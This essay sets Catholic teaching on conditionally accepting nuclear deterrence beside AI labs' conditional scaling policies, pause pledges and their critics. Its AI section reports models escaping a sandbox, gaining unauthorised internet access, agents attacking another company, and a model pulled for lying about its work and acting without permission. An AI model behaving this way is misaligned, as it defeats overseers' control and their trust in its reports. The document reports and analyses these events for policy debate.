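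John Paul had accepted deterrence as a minimum. If nuclear weapons do not make a country safer, deterrence does not provide even that. Benedict condemned the belief that they do, but he did not call possessing them wrong. He asked states that had the weapons, openly or secretly, and states that wanted them, to work for "a progressive and concerted nuclear disarmament". A president could comply by negotiating seriously while keeping his missiles in their silos.

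The Holy See went further in December 2014, when its delegation submitted a paper, *Nuclear Disarmament: Time for Abolition*, to a conference Austria hosted in Vienna on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons. Nebel and Reichberg (2015) reprinted it among the Church texts collected in *Nuclear Deterrence*. The paper was issued in the Holy See's name, and Francis sent the conference a separate message, so the paper carries less authority than its content might suggest.

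The paper contains two arguments against possession. The first is that the Church had provisionally accepted possession in 1982 as long as it was a step toward disarmament, and "this condition has not been fulfilled — far from it". The nuclear establishment had therefore "lost much of its legitimacy". The Holy See acknowledged that the superpowers had reduced their deployed weapons, but complained that both still had many more missiles than Cold War strategists had thought necessary for stable deterrence, even at the height of the conflict, and were spending enormous sums on modernising them. This is a fair reading of the condition if disarmament means elimination, but less so if deep cuts were enough.

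The other argument concerns intention, a problem the American bishops had only partly settled in 1983. Moralists who defended deterrence had separated keeping the weapons from using them. The Holy See replied that keeping an arsenal involves preparing to use it, by choosing targets, training crews, testing readiness and screening out operators who might object in conscience. In its view, because officials intend "mass destruction", the policy no longer stands on firm moral ground.

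The paper concedes that, by "a narrow casuistry", one might say that possessing nuclear weapons is not evil in itself, but it argues that possession comes "very close" because the weapons deter only by threatening masses of people with death. Elsewhere the Holy See declared that the time had come to affirm "the immorality of their possession". The two statements are consistent only if an act can be immoral in present circumstances without always being immoral.

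Some of the supporting evidence is weak. The Holy See pointed out that nuclear weapons had not stopped terrorists from attacking nuclear powers or smaller countries from fighting them. But the American bishops had accepted deterrence only to prevent nuclear attack, and neither fact shows that it fails to do that. The Holy See also listed accidents, false alarms and near misses, which are better evidence because any of them might have started the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent.

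### The ban treaty and Francis

In July 2017, 122 states voted at the UN to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its members to possess nuclear weapons or threaten to use them. No country with nuclear weapons took part. The Holy See signed and ratified the treaty on 20 September, the day it opened for signature. Three weeks later, its UN representative congratulated the campaigners who had won that year's Nobel Peace Prize for promoting the treaty (Auza, 2017, *Statement of H.E. Archbishop Bernardito Auza*).

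Ratifying the treaty legally bound the Holy See not to possess nuclear weapons, which it had never had. This was a political act and did not define doctrine. But a government that considered deterrence acceptable for the time being could hardly join a treaty that forbids every member to practise it.

On 10 November Francis spoke to a Vatican symposium on disarmament. Francis (2017), in *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the International Symposium*, first mentioned the catastrophic effects of any use of nuclear weapons. Then, taking into account the risk of an accidental detonation, he said that the threat to use them and "their very possession" must be "firmly condemned". Davenport (2017), in *Pope Condemns Having Nuclear Weapons*, reported from Rome that no pope had said this before. *America* quoted Beatrice Fihn, the head of the prize-winning campaign, who said the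 pope was "giving moral leadership".

Francis used the stronger word two years later at Hiroshima. In *Meeting for Peace* (2019), he called the military use of atomic energy immoral, "just as the possessing of nuclear weapons is immoral", and recalled that he had made this judgment in 2017. AsiaNews' *Pope in Japan* (2019) reported that he had added the words about possession to his prepared speech, and printed the version without them. The official Vatican text includes them. He repeated the point on the flight home, so the addition was deliberate.

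On the plane Francis told reporters that the judgment "must also be included in the Catechism", the Church's official summary of its teaching. The 1992 edition had expressed only "strong moral reservations" about deterrence. According to the Holy See's *Press Conference on the Return Flight to Rome* (2019), he condemned possession because an accident, or the madness of one government leader, could destroy humanity. When a journalist asked whether a country under attack could still defend itself, he answered that legitimate defence "always stands", though only as a last resort.

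A remark to journalists carries hardly any doctrinal weight. Francis's speeches of 2017 and 2019 carry more, but a pope who wants to settle a disputed moral question normally uses a more solemn document. The usual form for a pope's most important teaching is an encyclical, a letter to the whole Church. In his 2020 encyclical *Fratelli Tutti*, Francis called the total elimination of nuclear weapons a moral and humanitarian imperative, but did not repeat that possessing them is immoral.

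Catholics who prefer the older position sometimes use this difference in rank to dismiss what Francis said. But John Paul's sentence accepting deterrence comes from a message to a UN session, which a cardinal read out for him. If Francis's speech at Hiroshima lacks the authority to end the acceptance of deterrence, that message also lacked the authority to establish it.

### Whether the principle changed or the condition failed

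The Church had accepted nuclear deterrence on the condition that states work toward disarmament. When popes later turned against possessing nuclear weapons, they may have concluded that states were no longer meeting this condition, in which case deterrence could become acceptable again if states resumed that work. Or they may have decided that possessing nuclear weapons is always wrong. In that case, progress toward disarmament would not make possession acceptable, and the Church should perhaps admit that its earlier acceptance was a mistake.

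In the same way, the popes may still hold John Paul's principle and think that governments have broken his condition. If so, a government could make its deterrent morally acceptable again by disarming in earnest, even while it still had some weapons. Or the popes may now hold that a nuclear deterrent is wrong however quickly a government is reducing it.

Commentators disagree about how much the Holy See's position has changed. Gregory Reichberg, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, wrote in the 2015 collection that the Holy See had presented the difference as "more apparent than substantive", because historical circumstances had changed. The Arms Control Association's *Vatican Revises Stance on Deterrence* reported that the same 2014 paper revised a long-standing position. *Francis and the Bomb*, a scholarly essay, concludes that Francis made an original just-war argument and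 "broke with" the established view. Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, places him at the end of an "increasingly stringent critique" that the Holy See had developed over years.

The reasons Rome gave are a better guide than the labels. If the popes changed their judgment only because circumstances had changed, their reasons should be ones that did not apply in 1982.

| Reason given | When | Whether it applied in 1982 |
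|---|---|---|
| Governments have not met the condition of disarmament | 2014 | No, since John Paul was only then stating the condition to the UN |
| Deterrence gives other countries a motive to build nuclear weapons | 2014 | In part |
| Terrorists might obtain nuclear weapons | 2014 | Much less |
| An accident or a mad leader could cause a catastrophe | 2017, 2019 | Yes |
| Running a deterrent means preparing for mass killing | 2014 | Yes |

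The reasons at the top of the table support the view that the condition failed, but the last one does not. American missile crews trained and had assigned targets in 1982, and if such preparations make a deterrent immoral, John Paul was wrong to accept it. The Holy See wrote in 2014 that deterrence "can no longer" be considered morally sound, which implies that something had changed, but the facts behind its argument about intention had not. Reichberg has the same difficulty. He accepts that the older teaching was reasonable for its time and concludes that the 2014 paper had a sound basis for its judgment against deterrence. But he argues that nobody can judge deterrence separately from the use of the weapons, and that argument, if correct, was just as correct during the Cold War.

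Francis's own reason, the risk of accident or madness, was also not new, since John Paul had warned in 1982 of "the real danger of explosion". But a risk can become less tolerable the longer it lasts, as with an unsafe dam whose owners never finish emptying it. On this view, the two popes agreed about the danger, but by Francis's time it had lasted 35 years longer. His statement at Hiroshima that using atomic energy for war is a crime "today, more than ever" fits this reading.

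Francis's remarks on the plane fit less well with the view that he condemned possession only because governments had failed to meet the conditions for accepting deterrence. Asked about defensive war, he spoke of "an ethical progress, in questioning all these things". He had just described the rejection of the death penalty as the work of a developing conscience, and he had already changed the Catechism on that subject. If he thought of nuclear weapons in the same way, he believed the Church had come to see something it had missed.

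In these texts he never called possession "intrinsically" evil, the term Catholic moralists use for acts that no circumstances can justify. The reading that deterrence no longer met the conditions for its acceptance explains more of the documents, from Migliore in 2005 to the main argument of 2014. The new element is the argument about intention, which Grisez and his colleagues made in the 1980s. The Holy See adopted it without admitting that it conflicts with the 1982 sentence.

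The ban treaty helps with a practical problem that both readings share. If possession is immoral, a government may seem obliged to destroy all its weapons at once, although the popes kept asking for gradual disarmament by agreement. Under the treaty, a nuclear power that joins must take its weapons off operational status immediately and then destroy them under a binding plan. The treaty's members later set a ten-year limit for destruction, and an international authority would check the work. Deterrence would end on the day the state joined, because it would keep its warheads only until they could be dismantled and would no longer intend to use them. The treaty also sets a deadline and provides for someone to judge whether it has been met, both of which were missing from the American bishops' condition.

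### Catholic defenders of deterrence

Some Catholics reject the popes' recent judgment altogether. The American Society for the Defense of Tradition, Family and Property (TFP), a conservative lay organisation, argued that the United States should let New START end. TFP's *Why Nuclear Weapons Are Still Needed* answers Catholics who thought Francis's words obliged them to want the treaty extended. It calls the condemnation of possession "a profound rupture with the Catholic moral tradition" and a dangerous absolutism, and appeals to Augustine, Aquinas and the prudential judgments of the Cold War popes. It also argues that arms control rewards Russian cheating and that Moscow has consistently responded only to deterrence.

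TFP is right that Francis said something new and that Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. But the Cold War popes do not support TFP's defense of deterrence. John Paul accepted deterrence on the condition that it be a step toward disarmament, while TFP defends it as a replacement for arms control. The critics recorded in paragraph 198 of the American letter had feared that people would accept deterrence and drop the condition.

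Crisis Magazine reacted more mildly to the Japanese visit, though it placed the remark about possession in Nagasaki. It summarised the older position as holding that countries could licitly develop and possess weapons of mass destruction, provided they did so only to deter and as a step toward global disarmament. It said Francis had apparently gone beyond all his predecessors. The summary states the condition correctly, but "licit" is firmer than John Paul's "may still be judged morally acceptable", which makes the change look sharper.

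A stronger defence of deterrence starts from the risk that led Francis to condemn possession. A responsible government has to compare that risk with the risk of blackmail or attack if it gave up its weapons while its rivals kept theirs. The American bishops weighed the two in 1983, but Francis did not do so in his short statements.

The Holy See can reply that it never asked one side to disarm alone. It wants all nuclear powers to give up their weapons together, and the danger of blackmail is much smaller if they do. This answers the objection to the policy, but it does not quite tell an American president what to do while Russia and China refuse. He has been told both that he must disarm together with them and that possessing nuclear weapons in the meantime is immoral.

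### Leo XIV

Francis's successor, Leo XIV, has continued in the same direction. In October 2025 his representative at the UN, Archbishop Gabriele Caccia, called peace based on threats of mass destruction morally indefensible and strategically unsustainable, according to Independent Catholic News' *Holy See at UN* (2025). In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026, Leo described nuclear deterrence as the expression of relations between nations that are irrational and based on fear and force instead of law and trust.

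He presented his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 25 May 2026. Its main subject is artificial intelligence, but in presenting it he recalled the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Pope’s Historic Encyclical*. In chapter five he treats nuclear deterrence as only a supposed prerequisite of security, refers to the ban treaty and warns of a new arms race. Because this is an encyclical, its teaching on deterrence carries more authority than John Paul's message or Francis's speeches. Like Benedict, he doubts that security requires deterrence, rather than relying on the argument about intention. This doubt removes the reason for accepting deterrence but leaves open whether accepting it was ever a mistake.

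Leo also wrote that just war theory, "all too often" used "to justify every kind of war", is now outdated, and this passage may matter more to the American letter. Providence (2026), a journal on Christianity and foreign policy, observes that Francis had not gone this far, and that the tradition had already faced the crossbow, firearms and aerial bombing. The bishops had taken their rules of discrimination and proportionality from that tradition, so a reader might conclude that the pope had rejected the basis of their letter.

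Leo objects that governments have used just war theory to excuse wars, which is a reason to be stricter about wars. The encyclical still allows armed force as a last resort in legitimate self-defence, and a footnote in the passage reproduced by CCJR (2026) quotes Francis on the "rigorous conditions" that the Catechism sets for it. The rule against killing the innocent does not depend on the word "theory". Leo has made TFP's argument from tradition harder to make, since TFP can no longer quote Augustine and Aquinas on just war as if the present pope agreed about how to apply them.

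### The American bishops and Catholics in nuclear service

The American bishops' last full statement on deterrence as a body, issued in 1993, kept the 1983 acceptance on stricter terms. On paper, this leaves them more favourable to deterrence than Rome. But they had based that acceptance on the pope's evaluation and on further progress in disarmament. Popes have since reached a different evaluation, and the progress has been reversed, so by the bishops' own reasoning the acceptance has lost its support.

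Archbishop John Wester of Santa Fe has been the most persistent of the bishops who want the others to follow Rome. New Mexico has the Los Alamos and Sandia weapons laboratories, and many of their workers are his parishioners. In January 2022 he published a pastoral letter, *Living in the Light of Christ's Peace*, in which he wrote that his archdiocese, the birthplace of nuclear weapons, had a duty to support the ban treaty while working for universal and verifiable disarmament. A bishop's pastoral letter has teaching authority only in his own diocese, but Wester has used his to appeal for a wider conversation. In August 2025 he travelled to Hiroshima and Nagasaki with Archbishop Paul Etienne of Seattle and two American cardinals, Blase Cupich and Robert McElroy.

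The conference could grant his request by declaring that its 1983 condition for accepting deterrence has not been met and supporting the treaty's goal, without asking the United States to scrap its missiles alone. That would still mean giving up its 1993 position, and some bishops may fear the effect on Catholics who serve with the weapons.

Those Catholics still may not carry out an order to destroy a city, as was true in 1983. But it is now uncertain whether they may do their ordinary work when no such order comes. The bishops' acceptance of deterrence covered that work as long as the government kept the conditions. If the conditions are no longer met, the acceptance no longer justifies the work, and if possessing nuclear weapons is wrong in itself, it never did.

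Catholic moral theology never allows formal cooperation in a wrong, which means sharing the wrongdoer's intention. It may allow material cooperation, which means giving some help without sharing that intention, if there is a serious reason, and it allows this more easily the more remote the help is. A cook on a missile submarine gives only remote help. An officer who trains to turn the launch key, and means to turn it if ordered, is very close to formal cooperation, unless he intends to obey only an order to strike an isolated military target. A guard who keeps thieves out of a warhead depot would be doing useful work even by Francis's standard. The plant near Amarillo, where Bishop Matthiesen urged workers to think of resigning, both dismantles old warheads and refurbishes others, so a technician there might work on disarmament one month and deterrence the next.

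None of the papal texts requires anyone to resign. Francis condemned possession by governments but gave no instructions to soldiers or engineers. They owe his judgment serious attention, and a confessor could reasonably help one officer to leave and another to stay while he looked for a different post. Leaving can be difficult because American law recognises as conscientious objectors only people who oppose war in any form, so an officer who would fight with conventional but not nuclear weapons does not qualify. He can ask for a transfer or wait until his service ends.

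## Accepting AI scaling on condition that it leads to safety

Some AI developers defend scaling with an argument that resembles the bishops' acceptance of deterrence. Scaling means making AI systems more capable by using more computing power, data and training. These developers believe that scaling could end in catastrophe, but that it is acceptable for careful people to continue if it leads to safe AI.

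Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of disaster from building AI is not fixed like the odds of a dice throw, but depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their models. He thinks a careful company that also succeeds commercially can lower the risk from the whole industry, because rivals copy its practices to attract the same staff and customers. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", since authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he says, "we would stop".

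### The reasons for going on

One reason for continuing to scale is that safety research needs frontier models. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". That is a good reason to study today's models but a weaker one for building the next, since researchers could study the current ones for years. A defender of scaling has to add that each generation brings dangers the last one lacked, but this would be a reason to build a successor to every new model.

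Developers also say that others will build the models anyway. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a game in which each player gains by going on, but all end up worse off when everyone does. Suppose three companies would each stop if the other two did. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve little, so all three go on building. That is a sound reason for each company to continue, but it is at least as good a reason to seek an agreement.

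A third claim is that the company in front has time to stop and work on safety without falling behind. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up everyone else. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes him as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A lead therefore gives a company months at most to work on safety, and only if it is willing to lose the lead.

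These reasons don't establish when a developer should stop. The version of the argument that sets a limit allows scaling only while safeguards keep up with capabilities. Several companies have written this condition down, and one can check whether they specified how and when it will be assessed, who will judge whether it is met, and what happens if it isn't.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first scaling policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, the company defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. It committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. For instance, a model that could help people make biological weapons would need stronger protection against misuse and theft.

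This condition was nearly complete. The consequence was explicit, and the deadline was tied to capability rather than a calendar date, which suits a technology whose pace of progress nobody can predict. But Anthropic itself was the judge, and it left the measure for the highest levels largely undefined because it did not yet know what they would require.

The pledge had some effect. Anthropic (2026) reports, in announcing the policy's third version, that it switched on the stricter safeguards in May 2025 and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. But the pledge proved harder to apply than the company had expected. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, though the tests did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory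 trial to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared before the trial ended.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic also said that one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards it had promised for later levels. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, had judged that protecting a model against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

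In the new version, Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. Both concern a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic will delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic cannot yet do the same.

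Suppose that in 2027 three companies, including Anthropic, have models that can double the speed of AI research, and one of the others guards its model carelessly. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all its competitors are safe. Anthropic had this situation in mind when it rewrote the policy, though it said the situation had not yet arisen. The policy would not require it to delay, but it would have to publish a report on the risks. If it relied heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, its board and a separate trust that helps to oversee the company would have to approve the report.

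In other cases the chief executive and one company officer decide. Anthropic requires outside review only when a report covers highly capable models and leaves out important information. The reviewers may publish their disagreement but cannot stop anything. The company's public safety goals are "not hard commitments".

Anthropic can also change the condition, with its board's approval. A later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and 8 July. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that many outsiders think the company broke its word, and that some now consider any such promise worthless. Anthropic acknowledges that the old policy applied whatever other developers did, which supports the first complaint. By its account, though, it did not carry on after reaching a level it could not handle. It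 withdrew the promise before having to keep it at the levels where doing so would have been hardest.

### OpenAI's thresholds and safety cases

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, set two thresholds, High and Critical, for several dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, so its condition depended partly on competitors ten months before Anthropic's did. An internal group advises the company's leaders, who make the decisions.

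In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. By August, the company was rewriting the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter rule, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documents would amount to a safety case, an argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, like those engineers produce for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify it. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier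 AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a review before a model moved to the next stage.

| Policy | Measure | Date | Judge | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Safeguards matched to capability levels | Before reaching the next level | Anthropic | Pause |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | A strong argument that the risk is contained | Risk reports every three to six months | Chief executive and one officer; sometimes the board and trust | Delay in two situations; otherwise a published explanation |
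| OpenAI's thresholds, 2025 | High and Critical capabilities | Before release; for Critical, during development | Company leaders | No release, or no further development, without safeguards |
| OpenAI's safety cases, September 2026 | Evidence about risk, with no agreed standard yet | Before continuing a training run | Internal reviewers | The run should wait |

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, which suits a danger nobody can measure well. An aviation regulator can refuse an aircraft manufacturer's safety case, but OpenAI's safety cases go to its own staff, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board.

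### What stopped training in 2026

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was pausing some of its frontier training. Heath (2026) wrote in Time, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment in which engineers test it. OpenAI gave two reasons for the pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. One was a July incident in which its agents, AI systems that act on their own, attacked another company. The other was preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Both an incident and a stated condition therefore played a part, and outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold alone would have been enough. OpenAI released the model, GPT-6 Astra, within weeks.

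The next pause came in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI used its own agents to attack its defences and repaired the flaws they found.

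OpenAI began this halt after an incident and ended it on the basis of its own tests. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems in an earlier review. OpenAI told them it had repaired the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

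OpenAI also scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that, in internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI said the decision was separate from the training pause. Of all the halts, this is the clearest example of a safety standard working before anything went wrong.

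The standard applied to release, though, and OpenAI hoped to train future models from the same base. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision to withhold the model as normal business, since the model would not have been good for users. Even a company with no fear of catastrophe might withhold a product that lies to its customers.

On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, or how closely its behaviour follows its developers' intentions. The company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than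 a hundred others. Smaller research projects continued. If the improvements were not good enough by January, Anthropic would wait longer.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that no security incident prompted the decision. Amodei described it as one of several voluntary first steps that he hoped to formalise, not as the result of a written threshold. Freedom Bunker, which mixes reporting with hostile commentary, adds that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, but that claim needs a more reliable source.

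Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help make its successors more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, cites Reuters on this difference and notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. That day, at least, investors did not punish the company for waiting, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

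### The appeals and the accord

In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said "they don't want a pause", only the option of slowing down later (Fortune, 2026). Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, went further, comparing the coming acceleration to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction" and saying that companies must coordinate to slow the race.

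In September, Amodei called for an actual slowdown because AI systems were starting to help build their successors (recursive self-improvement) and July's incident had shown what badly aligned agents might do. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators access like that of employees. He also wanted democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and to seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. He insisted that pacing did not mean halting. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and a pause of 11 days is very short by comparison.

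Altman agreed, and promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but expected research to continue, with companies perhaps withholding new capabilities from the public. If Musk is right, a public pause might not affect the most dangerous part of the work. Governments were less receptive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Donald Trump's reply that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times saw the call as an attempt to curb China's development.

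On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Because the accord is voluntary, Trump's signature gave it publicity but did not make it enforceable.

The promise of embedded evaluators is the easiest to check. Six METR researchers have had access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, welcomes this but says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

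The company leaders asked for laws as well. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, supported mandatory national rules based on capabilities. In November Amodei proposed letting authorities block the training or release of models that fail safety standards, which would supply the outside judge and the consequence missing from Anthropic's own policy. The same day OpenAI suggested shared limits on capability, but did not say who would enforce them. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that companies' scores are hard to compare, and outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published.

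Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, thinks people should judge Anthropic by its lobbying. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), he says the company has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft that would override some state laws and narrow the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei has since promised to make strong legislation one of his top priorities, so his critics can watch which bills the company supports.

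*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) is also mainly about who should judge. Karpf agrees with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race, but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's promise to stop if he no longer believed AI could be built safely has the same weakness, because he would lose his business by reaching that conclusion. Mowshowitz adds that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be built safely, or why he would notice if it couldn't.

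### People who refuse the bargain

Other critics reject conditional scaling. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which many leading scientists signed. It called for a ban on developing AI that far surpasses people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported developing it. This proposal also sets conditions, but scientists and the public would judge whether they were met, instead of the developers, and the work would stop in the meantime.

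The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has studied AI risk since the early 2000s, doubts that careful developers could meet any such condition soon. Its researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that modern training produces systems whose aims nobody can reliably specify or inspect, and that a mistake with a system far cleverer than people might be impossible to correct. They answer the claim that others will build such systems anyway by calling for an international agreement to halt the work.

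MIRI and Amodei disagree mainly about whether lessons learned on weaker models will hold for much stronger ones. If they do, each generation makes the next one safer, and Amodei's strategy is reasonable. But if they stop holding once a system can outwit its makers, years of good results would give people false comfort. Nobody can safely test which is true, so this disagreement will probably outlast any one company's policy.

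In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and to pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, said that Amodei's waiting periods would still let the industry "get dangerously close to the line". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, doubted that regulators could determine a model's future dangers and feared that companies would continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

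Their own organisation, AI Futures Project, has also sketched a stricter condition. *How to pace the US frontier* favours a maximum level of risk, enforced by outside assessors, and gives the example of requiring a company to cause less than a 1 per cent risk of human catastrophe a month. Over a year, even that limit would allow a total risk of about 11 per cent. The rule would be precise, but it relies on the kind of measurement that Westover and Sheffield think nobody can yet make.

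### People who think the danger overstated

Conditional acceptance of scaling is also unnecessary if AI is not exceptionally dangerous. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it with ordinary security and regulation. They oppose drastic measures to stop its spread because they think concentrating AI in a few companies would make society more fragile. On this view, developers need good engineering and a fair legal system, but no special moral permission to scale.

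According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, thinks the weak point of Amodei's plan is the regulator, because Amodei does not explain how to keep in check the officials who would hold a kill switch over AI. Le Pogam also expects the largest companies to write the rules and shut out their competitors. These are good reasons to limit a regulator's powers and allow appeals against its decisions, but they do not show that companies should judge themselves.

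The July incident is evidence against the view that the danger is overstated, but it does not refute it, because people who hold that view can blame negligent security, which companies already know how to improve. Amodei thinks a more capable group of agents with similar faults could have done catastrophic damage. In September he worried that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers. By the autumn of 2027 people will be able to compare that forecast with what the models can do, although there may be little to observe if the safeguards hold.

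## How far the two conditional judgments are alike

The American bishops accepted nuclear deterrence as a step toward disarmament, and some AI developers ask people to accept scaling as a step toward safe AI. Published comparisons of the two judgments are hard to find. The writers who come closest, including Pope Leo XIV, use the nuclear analogy for other purposes.

### Leo XIV on "disarming" AI

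When Leo presented his encyclical on 25 May 2026, he said that AI "needs to be disarmed", and admitted that the word was strong. According to the Vatican's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he explained that the Church had worked for nuclear disarmament because any great technical power needs moral discernment and public control. "In a similar sense", he said, people must free AI from the thinking that turns it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death.

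Leo also compared AI with nuclear energy, which he said must serve everyone. This comparison is closer to what he meant, because a country can stop making bombs and keep its power stations. In paragraph 110 of the encyclical, quoted in America (2026), he writes that disarming AI "does not mean rejecting technology, but preventing it from dominating humanity". According to the magazine, the word also has a literal sense, since Leo wants to keep AI from deciding when a weapon fires.

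Paragraph 110 also touches on scaling, describing a "race for ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets" driven by the desire for geopolitical or commercial dominance. Leo objects to the motive behind the race. He did not call larger models wrong, ask for a halt or mention the 1983 letter. *'AI needs to be disarmed'*, an academic commentary, interprets him as wanting robust regulation rather than an end to development. That is right about development, but Leo also wants AI out of monopoly control and open to public debate. The Arms Control Association quotes his remark that "merely regulating it is insufficient".

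Leo accepts AI conditionally. In paragraph 126 of the Vatican's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), he writes that people can embrace technological progress "provided that we do not abandon the very essence of our humanity". In paragraph 129 he borrows John Paul II's test of whether progress makes human life "more human". John Paul therefore supplied a condition for both deterrence and AI, but Leo's acceptance is different in kind. John Paul accepted deterrence as a minimum that should satisfy nobody, while Leo treats human inventiveness as a gift that people can misuse. An AI developer who asks the public to tolerate a dangerous stage to reach a safer one makes an argument closer to John Paul's.

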